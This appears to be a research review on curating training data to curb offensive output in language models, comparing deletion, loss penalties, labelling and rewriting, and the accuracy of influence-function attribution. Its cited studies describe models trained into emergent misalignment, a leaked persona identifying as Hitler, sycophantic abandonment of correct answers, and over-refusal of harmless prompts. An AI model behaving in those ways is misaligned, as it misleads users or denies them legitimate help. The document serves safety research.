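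The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the two tests measure different things. The layer-by-layer test shows whether a model is about to produce a toxic word, while Li and colleagues' probes show whether it can tell toxic text from harmless text. A model could recognise toxic text without being about to produce it. Coalson and colleagues did not test whether their penalised model could still recognise abuse, and running Li and colleagues' probes on it would help settle the matter.

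Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They continued training OLMo-1B on four billion tokens, about 5% of them from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. In one version they left the toxic tokens out of the loss, and in another they penalised the model for predicting them. Both versions kept these tokens as context for predicting later ones. If a moderator replies to an insult with "Removed for personal abuse", a model has to interpret the insult to predict the reply.

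Both versions were better at recognising toxic comments than a model trained normally on the same Reddit text, and wrote less toxic text. Training only on the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, so the gain depended on the toxic ones. This is encouraging for suppression, but the test used probes to recognise toxic comments from a public dataset, which is easier than explaining why a veiled insult is insulting.

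Wang and colleagues also use a different penalty from Coalson and colleagues. They add −log(1−*p*) to the loss for a toxic token with probability *p*. This pushes the token's score down in proportion to *p*, so the push fades as the token becomes unlikely. With Coalson and colleagues' penalty, the push is proportional to 1−*p*. For a token with a probability of 0.01, the two pushes are 0.01 and 0.99. Coalson and colleagues' penalty therefore keeps pushing hard against tokens the model would hardly ever write, which could do more damage to how the model represents them.

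Even the gentler penalty hurt performance on harmless Reddit posts, where perplexity was 17.9 with the penalty and 17.1 when the model ignored the toxic tokens. Wang and colleagues also found that penalising sentences that were only possibly toxic made the model slightly worse, so they restricted the penalty to clear cases. Influence rankings contain many false alarms, which is a good reason to ignore doubtful tokens and penalise only those that a person or a second method has confirmed.

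One argument for removal is that a model doesn't need to read a kind of text to recognise it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical words from training data and found that probes could still distinguish medical from other text almost as well as before. With further training, their model learned to refuse medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model did. They think this works because the model only has to detect words it has never learned. They don't expect the same for toxicity, because a filtered model still sees most of the words used in insults, just not in insulting combinations. Their filtered models were also poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, and the distinction between an insult and a report of one may be similarly fine.

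Suppressing offensive output has a disadvantage even if the model can still recognize offensive language. Discussing such language sometimes means writing it, as when a historian asks for the wording of a propaganda poster. A company may want a model that explains slurs without ever writing them, but a lexicographer would find it frustrating. In a related test, Wang and colleagues trained a model on facts about invented authors but excluded their names from the loss. The model named an author in 4% of its answers, compared with 34% after ordinary training, and often wrote "he" or "she" instead. The share of fully correct answers fell from 28% to 21%.

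### Marking text as offensive

Marking avoids this problem because the model still learns to write the offensive text, but only after a particular label. Researchers call this conditional training. An ordinary model learns the overall mixture,

$$P(\text{text})=P(\text{off})\,P(\text{text}\mid\text{off})+P(\text{ok})\,P(\text{text}\mid\text{ok})$$

where "off" stands for offensive and "ok" for acceptable. If 4% of replies in the training data are insults, a model that has learned the mixture perfectly will write insults about 4% of the time. A model that has seen a label in front of each reply learns the two parts separately, and the developer can then ask for the acceptable part alone.

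In 2020, Gehman and colleagues put "toxic" or "nontoxic" markers in front of documents and trained GPT-2 further on them. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues, 2023) compared a numerical toxicity score with a plain sentence stating whether the text was toxic. The sentence worked better, reducing the probability of toxic output by up to 61%, and the model became slightly better at detecting bias. But when Li and colleagues tried the sentence method, the result depended heavily on the test. Their model scored 19.0 on ToxiGen, compared with 41.4 for the model trained on filtered text without labels, but 30.1 compared with 31.2 on RealToxicityPrompts.

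The label doesn't have to mention toxicity. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web address in front of it during training. Asking the finished model to write as if for Wikipedia reduced the toxicity of its output more than the same prompt did for an ordinary model. With this method, nobody has to classify the documents, but it can only separate websites, and many websites carry both decent and vile comments.

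Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tested marking at a larger scale, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 600 billion tokens. They inserted a warning token at a random 5% of positions in harmful documents and never in safe ones. As the trained model writes, a search procedure generates several possible continuations and discards the half in which the warning token is most likely to come next.

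They measured how often the model fulfilled harmful requests after further training on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training. The rate was 38.8% with ordinary data and 43.8% with only the safest documents, which supports the view that removing harmful text can make a model less safe. Adding rewritten versions of harmful documents, examples of refusals and moral lessons reduced the rate to 20.0%. Also adding the warning token and the search lowered it to about 8%.

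Maini and colleagues also report a rate of about 30% when they used the warning token only in later training, and conclude that marking has to start early. The comparison may exaggerate the importance of timing, because the model with the 8% rate also appears to have had the rewritten documents and refusals, while the other started from ordinary training.

A year later, some of the same researchers studied timing more carefully in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They trained models on safe text for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of training before adding the marked and rewritten documents. With the search procedure, adding these documents from the start gave the safest models. It also made safe and harmful text easiest to separate with a probe, so marking may provide the clear representation that Li and colleagues want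 without any extra 4chan posts. With ordinary generation, adding the documents after 20% or 60% of training was better, and training on safe text throughout gave the least safe model before any instruction training. Adding them early caused slightly more refusals of harmless requests with the search procedure. These tests all concern harmful requests in general, so they are only indirect evidence about insults.

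Marking can also work in later training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 24,000 toxic but persuasive Reddit replies and added an instruction to each prompt asking for a mean reply. Because the instruction explains the rudeness, the training does less to make the model rude in general. When the instruction was removed after training, four of the five versions led to replies that were less harassing than those from ordinary training followed by a safety instruction. Blunt wording such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response" worked better than milder wording, and asking for a reply that would trigger a moderation system did not work.

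All of these methods depend on marking the right texts. If a classifier does the marking, it will miss most veiled insults, and the model will learn that they belong with acceptable text. The model could then produce polite-sounding contempt even when asked for acceptable text. A curator could use influence scores to trace these insults back to unmarked training texts and mark those too.

### When the mark leaks

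The more basic weakness of marking is that the offensive behaviour is still in the model, and prompts other than the original label can bring it out. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on data that would normally lead them to identify as Hitler, but with an added instruction to answer as a well-known 20th-century person might. The finished models identified as Hitler 90% of the time when given that instruction and never without it. With no system prompt (a standing instruction from the developer), they gave harmful answers to other questions 2% of the time, compared with 11% for models trained without the instruction, but some test prompts raised their rate to 13%. In a related experiment with a different instruction, even a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless character made harmful answers more common.

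Other prompts can bring back behaviour learned under a made-up label, even though users are unlikely to type the label itself by accident. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a special token meaning "quarantine". After further training on risky advice, every test prompt that resembled the training instruction brought back some of the bad behaviour. Ordinary English synonyms for the token often did so too, and so did instructions saying that the model was not in quarantine. This is worrying for offensive language because a developer might naturally write "do not be toxic" in the system prompt of a model that learned its insults under the label "toxic".

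Developers can at least look for such leaks before release. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that the prompts that most strongly bring back suppressed behaviour tend to produce activations close to those the training label produces. A developer could run a large set of ordinary system prompts through the model, rank them by how close their activations are to the label's, and test the closest first.

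## Do influence scores find the right examples?

Deleting, correcting, penalising and marking texts all depend on ranking the right texts highest. "Right" can mean that the texts are offensive or that they caused the model's behaviour. Researchers can check whether a text is offensive by reading it, but to check whether it affected the model's behaviour, they have to retrain the model without it. So far, influence scores have done better in retraining tests than in comparisons with safety labels.

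### Offensive texts and harmless look-alikes

The benchmark *DATE-LM* measures how well each method ranks unsafe conversations, which make up less than 1% of the data, above harmless ones. In a harder version, the harmless set also includes safe answers to toxic prompts, most of them refusals. The table gives the AUPRC (about 1 for a random ranking) for Llama 3.2 1B, averaged over three collections of unsafe conversations. Activation similarity compares a model's internal activations on two texts and needs no gradients.

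| Method | Without look-alikes | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (classifier) | 82.7 | 81.7 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B (classifier) | 78.2 | 76.6 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool (classifier) | 26.9 | 25.3 |
| Activation similarity | 75.9 | 59.7 |
| LESS (gradients, cosine) | 69.5 | 48.1 |
| Plain gradients, cosine | 68.6 | 51.0 |
| EK-FAC | 60.9 | 33.4 |
| Plain gradients, raw product | 55.0 | 30.2 |

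The look-alikes hardly affected the classifiers, but the gradient methods' scores fell by between a quarter and almost half. In theory, an exact influence score would avoid this drop by putting refusals near the bottom of the list, because training on a refusal makes a model less likely to comply. *DATE-LM* attributes the drop to similarities in style between the refusals and the unsafe answers.

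The problem persisted on a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the look-alikes lowered activation similarity's score from 98.9 to 58.5 and gradient cosine's from 56.7 to 44.2.

When a good classifier already covers a kind of harm, it is therefore a better tool than attribution for finding offensive texts. The classifier's quality matters, since OpenAI's tool did worse than every other method in the table. Attribution is more useful for harms that no classifier covers, such as the gender bias in Pan and colleagues' occupation test.

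### Bad advice of unequal strength

Unsafe examples can differ a lot in how much they change a model, which a safe-or-unsafe label doesn't show. Paulo and colleagues tested this by training OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples, all of them wrong career advice. After training, about 45% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained. For each way of choosing which examples to remove, they used 12 combinations of random starting point and data order.

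Removing a random fifth barely changed the rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing the examples that WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference.

The rise to 55% is more surprising because those models were trained on fewer examples of bad advice. One of the least influential examples recommends a free beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years' experience. One of the most influential tells someone to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. The mild examples probably weaken the effect of the extreme ones. If insults work the same way, deleting mildly rude posts and leaving the vicious ones could make a model worse.

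The rate fell only to 40% because the remaining examples were more than enough to misalign the model. Training on a random 5% of the data produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. The choice of examples mattered more in such small sets, where the rate ranged from about 20% to 60% depending on which 5% was used.

They also split the ranking into ten equal parts and trained a separate set of models on each. Compared with a random tenth, the most influential tenth raised misalignment by 20 percentage points and the least influential tenth lowered it by 20. Misalignment mostly followed the ranking in between, so the scores are informative about the middle of the list too.

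In another test, half the advice was good and half was bad. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC (the chance that a random bad example ranks above a random good one) of 0.9998. EK-FAC's AUC was only 0.917. Yet when each method removed a fifth of the data, the models trained on EK-FAC's filtered data were slightly less misaligned.

WildGuard removed only slightly more bad advice than EK-FAC. The fifth of the data that WildGuard removed was all bad advice, which left 37.5% of the remaining data bad. About 4% of the fifth that EK-FAC removed was good advice, which left 38.5% bad. EK-FAC more than made up for this difference by removing examples that did more damage. A curator who could remove half the data would probably do better with WildGuard, which would find nearly all the bad advice. Influence scores are more useful when there is only time or money to deal with some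 of it.

WildGuard is a weak baseline in these tests because it wasn't designed to grade how bad an unsafe example is. So Paulo and colleagues also had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and overconfidence. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples by these ratings changed the models less than selecting them by influence.

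The scores seem fairly robust to the choice of test questions. Scores based on half of the 44 questions worked about as well as those based on all of them, and scores based on one type of question, such as safety questions, also predicted behaviour on the other types.

### A different model, a different ranking

The most damaging examples for one model may not be the most damaging for another. When Paulo and colleagues trained the same model twice with different random seeds, the two sets of influence scores had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 on car advice, and sometimes negative on career and educational advice.

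Retraining gave more encouraging results. For OLMo, scores from other models usually still separated harmful examples from less harmful ones, but the gap was smaller than with OLMo's own scores. Scores didn't reliably agree more between models of the same family than between models of different families. For Qwen 2.5 7B, scores from the 14B version produced only half the gap that the 7B model's own scores did.

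This limits how much money a company can save by scoring with a small stand-in model. It also means a published list of "influential" offensive texts, unlike a list of offensive texts, would go out of date with the next model.

### Texts that match the behaviour without causing it

A web page about a villain may closely match a model's villainous answers without having caused them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this with four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They trained the models on subtly harmful advice and looked for features that became stronger, where a feature is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept. Amplifying a single one of these features in an ordinary model caused as many as 62% of its answers to be misaligned, compared with at most 35% after the harmful training.

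They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated the features. The top documents were full of villains and domination. Further training on these documents didn't reliably make a model misaligned, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did.

So the form of a text matters as well as its subject. A chatbot answers questions, and an answer in its training data shows it how to behave, whereas a story about a cruel king may only teach it about cruel kings. But Vetter and colleagues trained finished chatbots on these documents, so their experiment can't rule out that similar documents helped to create the features during the original training.

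In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) studied the original training directly, using small models they trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They collected every sentence they could find that contained a certain grammatical pattern or stated a certain fact, then trained one model with those sentences and one without. When only the model trained with them got a test item right, those sentences should be responsible, so the researchers checked how many of the ten most influential sentences were among them.

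The share was as high as 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30% for sentences like "The boy hurt himself". For facts, it was at most 35% with one training collection and 26% with Wikipedia. A keyword search found the "himself" sentences perfectly, but did worse than the best influence method on most of the other tests.

Many of the other highly ranked sentences were indirectly relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model with "The boy hurt himself". For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, 66% of the top sentences from Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. The sentences with only one name may still have helped, since a model trained on many sentences about Paris is more likely to output "Paris". Sindlinger and colleagues didn't retrain without them, so we don't know whether they did.

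For offensive language, a respectful article about the group that an insult targets is like a sentence that mentions only Paris. Even if training on the group's name in such an article makes the insult slightly more likely, deleting the article would be a bad repair, and relabelling it as offensive would be worse. Sindlinger and colleagues themselves warn that influence functions could lead people to remove data wrongly identified as harmful.

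### Scoring against a concept

Influence scores can pick out the wrong examples partly because a test item contains much more than the behaviour a curator cares about. Kowal and colleagues give an example in which a model, asked about revenge, recommends buying a weapon on the black market and also mentions identity checks, privacy and free-speech laws. When they grouped the training data by theme, ordinary influence functions linked this answer to legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

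Their method, Concept Influence, measures each text's effect on the concept instead. If *a*(*q*) is the activation on test item *q* and *v* is the direction that corresponds to, say, "evil", the score is

$$\text{score}_v(z,q)=-\nabla\big(v\cdot a(q)\big)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

The minus sign is there because a harmful example lowers the loss on a bad answer but raises the strength of the concept. For the revenge answer, the top themes were now slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

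Kowal and colleagues retrained models on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad (extreme opinions, wrong medical advice, insecure code or faulty school mathematics). Removing the examples that either method ranked highest made the models less "evil", but Concept Influence did better on all four datasets.

They also tried a shortcut that measures how strongly each training text activates the concept, without using gradients. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with almost 20 minutes for the full method. It worked well when the training data resembled the bad behaviour, but sometimes failed completely on the faulty mathematics, because wrong sums contain nothing overtly evil. It could also miss veiled insults if the concept direction comes from openly abusive examples.

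In Kowal and colleagues' test on real conversations, 2–3% of which were toxic, the shortcut did best. Training on the 5% of examples it ranked safest gave an "evil" score of 0.8 out of 100, compared with 2.3 for training on all the examples. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions on the smallest subsets, though the difference was within the margin of error. The full method is therefore mainly worth using when the harmful examples don't look like the behaviour they cause.

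### How well scores predict retraining

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, measured accuracy more directly. They trained GPT-2 400 times on different parts of a dataset and tested how well influence scores predicted the resulting changes in loss on 50 test items. To predict the effect of removing a group of examples, they added up the examples' scores. The average rank correlations between prediction and result were:

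| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | 0.18 |

MAGIC works backwards through every step of the training run to calculate each example's effect. SOURCE approximates this from a few checkpoints, while EK-FAC and TrackStar use only the finished model. TrackStar also compresses the gradients to save space.

A correlation of 0.26 is low, but it can still help with large groups of texts. Suppose the same correlation holds for single texts, and that scores and true effects both follow a bell curve. Then about 31% of the texts in the top fifth by score are also in the top fifth by true effect, compared with 20% of texts picked at random. Removing the whole top fifth by score would have noticeably more effect than removing a random fifth, as Paulo and colleagues found. But a curator who blames one post for the model's behaviour will usually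 be wrong. With MAGIC's correlation, about 90% of the top fifth by score would also be in the top fifth by true effect.

MAGIC needs the intermediate states of the training run, which companies that publish only the final model don't provide. It also has to work back through the whole run for each test item or combined set of test items. It is therefore most realistic for further training that the curator controls. Quirke and colleagues used it this way on a seven-billion-parameter model that they had trained on biology texts. Removing the 10% of tokens that most helped the model on a biosecurity test raised its loss on that test by 0.062, while removing random tokens raised it by 0.003.

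### Where the errors come from

MAGIC's success suggests that, at least for GPT-2, most of EK-FAC's error doesn't come from adding up the effects of single examples. EK-FAC's approximation of the curvature is a likely source.

The standard formula assumes a bowl-shaped loss, but a neural network's loss curves downwards in some directions. If the curvature in one direction is −0.5, dividing by it reverses the sign, and a text that made an insult more likely can get a negative score. The usual fix, called damping, adds a constant to every curvature to make them all positive. Sindlinger and colleagues note that damping also changes what the score estimates, so the score no longer corresponds exactly to the effect of deleting a text and retraining.

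Too much damping makes the curvature irrelevant. In the earlier model with two parameters and curvatures of 1 and 4, text A scores 3.5 and text B scores 1.5. Adding 100 to both curvatures changes the scores to 0.049 for A and 0.058 for B, so B ranks first, as it does if we ignore curvature.

EK-FAC adds errors of its own because it simplifies the curvature. It leaves out the part that comes from the network's nonlinearity, ignores interactions between layers, and approximates what remains within each layer. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) measured how much error these simplifications add, using networks small enough to calculate the exact Hessian. The networks recognized handwritten digits, and the team retrained them about 5,000 times for each setting.

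Better approximations of the curvature generally gave better influence scores, but the most harmful simplification depended on how long the network had trained. After 10 passes through the data, leaving out the network's nonlinearity accounted for 72% of the total loss in accuracy. After 1,000 passes, it accounted for only 5%, while ignoring interactions between layers accounted for 47%. Scores also got worse as networks got deeper, which is discouraging for language models with dozens of layers. But these networks were tiny and designed differently from language models. For OLMo, Paulo and colleagues found EK-FAC only slightly better than gradient cosine, which doesn't use curvature.

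If a curator deletes a post and retrains with a different random seed, the seed causes some of the change in the model. According to Hong and colleagues, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) attributes much of the apparent error in influence functions to this randomness. Averaging scores over several training runs helps, but it multiplies the computation required.

Adding up influence scores can also underestimate the effect of deleting repeated texts. Deleting one of the dozen copies of the racist joke might raise the loss on an insult by 0.01, and deleting all twelve might raise it by 1, but the separate effects add up to only 0.12. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work in which influence functions predicted the order of such group effects well but sometimes got their size badly wrong. A curator can therefore trust a ranking of groups more than an estimate of how much deleting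 a group will help. It also makes sense to group near-identical texts before scoring them.

A text's length also distorts its score. Suppose the test gradient is (1, 0). A long article contains one insult, which contributes (2, 0) to the article's gradient, and a lot of ordinary prose, which contributes (0, 10). The article's raw product with the test gradient is 2, and its cosine similarity is about 0.2. A three-word fragment with gradient (0.1, 0) has a raw product of 0.1 and a cosine similarity of 1. The fragment therefore ranks first by cosine, even though the article contributed twenty times as much to the bad output.

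Normalised gradients can favour fragments. In Sindlinger and colleagues' rankings for facts, which used them, 22% of the top sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The raw product instead favours texts with very large gradients, and it did worse overall in *DATE-LM*. A reasonable compromise is to use cosine similarity on chunks of similar length and ignore the shortest ones.

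All of these errors are accidental, but people who contribute training data can also manipulate influence scores on purpose.

### The argument over large language models

For years, influence functions required too much computation to use on large language models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used EK-FAC to apply them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Before that, the largest models anyone had applied them to were image models with 300 million parameters.

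Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions mostly don't work on these models. They trained Llama 2 on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, then traced its harmful answers back to the training data. When half the data was harmful, the top-ranked example was harmful at least 92% of the time for every method. With 230 harmless examples, this fell to 7.3% for DataInf and 0.1% for the plain gradient product, while activation similarity stayed at 97.7%. For example, DataInf traced instructions for insider trading to a harmless answer about recycling paper.

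Random guessing would have been right 8% of the time, so a result of 0.1% can't be noise. A few harmless examples with very large gradients probably ranked first for almost every test item. If so, the problem is using raw dot products, and cosine similarity should help.

The team's later results support this explanation. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li and colleagues searched for 250 harmful examples in a set of about 5,000. Ordinary influence functions had an AUPRC of 9 to 22, depending on the model, while LESS, which uses cosine similarity, had 59 to 73. Their method, which also uses activations, scored almost 100. They argue that ordinary gradients spread each example's effect too thinly over billions of parameters.

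The 2024 paper also objects, more fundamentally, that influence functions measure changes in a model's parameters when what matters is its behaviour. Training on harmful examples and training on harmless ones both moved Llama 2's parameters by a distance of 0.13, but the harmful training raised the success rate of attacks by 91 percentage points and the harmless training by less than one.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because two models' parameters can move the same distance in different directions, and an influence score depends on the direction because it multiplies the parameter change by the test gradient. The team makes a more serious argument that damping swamps the curvature in large models, which would explain why the methods that used curvature did little better than the gradient product. However, they tested DataInf and LiSSA, an iterative method, but not EK-FAC.

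Li and colleagues also didn't retrain Llama 2 without the examples that each method identified as causing the harmful answers. They assumed that the harmful examples were the influential ones, which is reasonable when 20 examples undo a model's safety training. The assumption is less reasonable when the bad examples differ in strength, as in Paulo and colleagues' data, where the method that was better at detecting bad advice was slightly worse as a filter. In a separate test, on recognising emotions and transforming sentences, Li and colleagues did train models on the examples each method selected, and activation similarity again performed best. A curator should therefore try activation similarity before computing gradients.

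Changing the test item can also improve a poor ranking. In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) found that plain EK-FAC identified few of the training images responsible for a planted error in image models. They then altered the test image and its label and looked for training images whose influence dropped sharply. This identified the responsible images much more reliably, and retraining without them removed the error. When the test item is an insult, it might similarly help to subtract each training text's score on a polite sentence about the same group from its score on the insult.

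## Which changes the model more, removal or correction?

A fair comparison requires training two models, one with the top-ranked examples deleted and one with the same examples corrected, and testing both. Few researchers have done this. The best comparisons use chatbots and mostly measure whether a model fulfils harmful requests. Some of those requests are for insults or mockery, so the results are indirect evidence about offensive language.

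### Deleting or swapping preference pairs

Goodfire made the clearest comparison, using the preference data that had made OLMo 2 7B more willing to fulfil certain harmful requests. Its researchers ranked all 378,000 pairs with the probe and took the top 30,000, about 8% of the data. They deleted these pairs in one training run and swapped the accepted and rejected answers in another. Both runs started from the model just before preference training. The researchers tested the resulting models on 120 prompts from a collection of real conversations, with 100 answers to each.

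Deletion reduced harmful answers by 63%, and swapping reduced them by 78%. So 37% of the problem remained after deletion and 22% after swapping.

Swapping suited this dataset because most of the top pairs had a harmful answer marked as accepted and a refusal marked as rejected. The way the dataset was built probably explains this. Several language models answered each prompt, GPT-4o graded the answers, and the answer with the best grade was marked as accepted. The rejected answer was chosen at random from the rest. If the grader gave credit for following instructions, an answer that did what the user asked could easily beat a refusal.

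Swapping also made the model slightly worse at school mathematics, and the decline grew with the number of pairs swapped, whereas deletion had no noticeable effect. A likely reason is that some of the 30,000 pairs were already correctly labelled. Deleting a good pair removes one example among hundreds of thousands, but swapping it trains the model to prefer the worse answer. Both methods made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

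A cruder method did better than either. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, and Goodfire's researchers calculated what share of each model's accepted answers appeared in the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. They then dropped every pair containing an answer from any of the four models with the highest shares, which reduced harmful answers by 84% with no significant loss in mathematics.

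This probably removed much more data, though. If all twenty models contributed equally, dropping four would remove about 37% of the pairs, or 139,000, so the result doesn't show that filtering by source works better than filtering individual pairs. Different rankings also gave different sets of four models. The most effective set came from comparing each pair with 150 examples of the behaviour one at a time and keeping the highest similarity, instead of averaging the examples into one probe.

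### Why correction can do more

OLMo learned from its pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for training on preference pairs. For a pair with accepted answer *a* and rejected answer *b*, the loss is −log *p*, where

$$p=\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}-\log\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_0(b)}\right]\right)$$

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability it assigned before preference training, β sets the strength of the training, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. We can read *p* as the model's confidence that *a* is the better answer.

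Swapping the answers turns *p* into 1−*p*, just as flipping a label does for a detector, so Kong and colleagues' formula for relabelling also applies here. It estimates the effect of a swap as 1/(1−*p*) times that of a deletion. At the start of preference training π equals π₀, so *p* is 0.5 and a swap has twice the estimated effect of a deletion. Goodfire's 63% improvement couldn't have doubled, because the behaviour can't fall by more than 100%. The formula describes small changes, and further gains shrink as the behaviour becomes rare.

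More importantly, deleting every bad example can at best produce the model that would have existed without them. If that model would still be offensive, deletion can't fix it, but training on corrected examples can make it less offensive.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OLMo 3 7B gave up a correct answer when the user objected. The rate was 12% before preference training and 35% after training on 125,000 pairs, about half of the preference data. Deleting all of those pairs would return the rate to 12%, but training on them with every pair reversed lowered it to 0.6%.

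Nobody would want to use the reversed model, because reversing the pairs teaches it to prefer a much smaller model's answers in general, including the mistakes. Qwen3-32B wrote all the accepted answers in those pairs, and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. But the experiment does show that training on the opposite preference can push a behaviour well below its starting level.

### Probe, gradients or a judge

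The ranking method also affected Goodfire's results. The probe and the gradient method, an adaptation of LESS, both used the same 150 examples of the bad behaviour. The researchers did not give these examples to the judge, GPT-5-mini. It scored the toxicity of both answers in each pair, and the researchers ranked the pairs by the difference between the two scores.

The probe gave the largest reduction when 30,000 pairs were deleted or swapped, but the judge and the gradient method did better when only 3,000 were deleted. Once built, the probe was by far the cheapest to run, and the judge was the most expensive. A curator who wants to delete only a few thousand pairs should probably still use the judge, especially since it needs no examples of the behaviour. However, it may miss veiled insults.

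### Rewriting the answer

Instruction data has one answer per prompt, so correcting an example means writing a new answer. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this kind of correction on four language models with one to seven billion parameters. They mainly studied abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that nobody can answer. In one training example, a user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know?", and the answer describes similarities anyway. The rewritten answer says that the model doesn't know.

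They ranked the training examples with EK-FAC and took two sets, the 2.5% that should most increase abstention and the 2.5% that should most decrease it. They then deleted each set, doubled its weight, or rewrote its answers, and did the same to random sets of equal size. All runs for a given model used the same training order, so shuffling can't explain the differences.

Deleting examples or giving them extra weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and trying other weights didn't help. Rewriting them had strong effects in both directions. The smallest model originally abstained on 35% of unanswerable questions. Rewriting random examples as abstentions raised this to 39%, while rewriting the examples that had discouraged abstention raised it to 49%. The share of its abstentions that were appropriate fell from 66% to 62%.

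Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using OLMo 2 7B. In the table, higher scores are better. XSTest is a set of prompts that look dangerous but are mostly harmless, such as a question about killing a computer process, so a drop in this score suggests over-refusal.

| Change to the training data | Examples changed | Harmful prompts | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
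| None | None | 0.792 | 0.516 |
| Deleted | Those that discourage refusal | 0.784 | 0.516 |
| Deleted | Random | 0.763 | 0.600 |
| Rewritten as refusals | Those that discourage refusal | 0.831 | 0.368 |
| Rewritten as refusals | Those that encourage refusal | 0.880 | 0.252 |
| Rewritten as refusals | Random | 0.795 | 0.504 |

Rewriting examples that already encouraged refusal produced the largest gain on harmful prompts, from 0.792 to 0.880, but lowered the XSTest score from 0.516 to 0.252. That is a poor trade for most chatbots, and a curator looking for bad examples wouldn't flag those examples anyway. Rewriting the flagged ones raised the score on harmful prompts to 0.831 and lowered XSTest to 0.368, which is still a much bigger change than deletion made.

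The amount of over-refusal is hard to judge from these results. The same rewriting that halved the XSTest score raised the score on another set of harmless prompts from 0.644 to 0.764, although higher scores should be better on both. XSTest scores also fell when Luo and colleagues rewrote answers to encourage compliance, which ought to reduce over-refusal. A curator should read a sample of the refusals before relying on any of these numbers.

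Bad corrections can also change the model a lot. Rewriting a random 2.5% of the answers to encourage compliance lowered the score on harmful prompts from 0.792 to 0.346, while deleting a random 2.5% lowered it only to 0.763. So an automatic rewriter with a systematic fault could do far more damage than a deletion rule that often picks the wrong examples.

### What makes an example worth rewriting

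To see what rewriting had changed, Luo and colleagues recalculated the influence scores in the abstention experiment using the new answers. They kept the model, the test items and the curvature fixed. Examples that had discouraged abstention now encouraged it, and their scores moved more than those of any other group. This is not very surprising, because the new answers closely resembled the abstentions in the test items. But it confirms that a prompt can be useful for teaching something even if its original answer taught the opposite.

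The examples that most resemble the target behaviour are not always the best ones to rewrite. Luo and colleagues also chose examples by how strongly the model's activations indicated an unanswerable question. Rewriting these to discourage abstention worked about as well as rewriting examples chosen by influence, but rewriting them to encourage abstention did little, probably because many of the answers were already abstentions. Similarly, a curator who finds prompts about ethnic groups and rewrites the answers to be respectful will gain little if most of the answers are already respectful.

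In a test on the smallest model, influence functions chose better examples for rewriting than any of the alternatives, which included training loss, plain gradient products and TRAK, a faster gradient-based attribution method. This suggests that EK-FAC scores may be a good guide to which answers are worth changing, even though they often predict the effects of deletion poorly.

Luo and colleagues say their method is most natural when the right answer is clear, as with abstention and refusal. The right answer is often less clear for offensive text. If a user asks for help with an angry letter and the answer adds a slur, replacing the whole answer with a refusal would teach the model to refuse people who want to complain. Someone has to remove the slur and keep the complaint, which takes more skill than choosing from a list of standard refusals.

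### When rewriting keeps the prejudice

Rewriting did worse than removal in an experiment with ordinary text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) trained small language models from scratch on about 100 million words of children's books, subtitles, Wikipedia and transcribed speech. Two classifiers, one of them Detoxify, marked 3.4% of the sentences as toxic or hateful. Llama 3.3 70B rewrote these sentences politely for one version of the data, preserving their meaning, and the researchers removed them from another.

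The researchers measured bias by checking whether a model gave more probability to stereotyped sentences than to sentences that contradict the stereotype. Dropping the toxic sentences reduced this bias significantly but made the model slightly worse at language. Rewriting them made the model slightly better at language but barely reduced the bias. As a control, the researchers dropped an equal number of harmless sentences. This hurt the model's language skills just as much but reduced bias less, so the smaller corpus can't explain the benefit of dropping toxic sentences.

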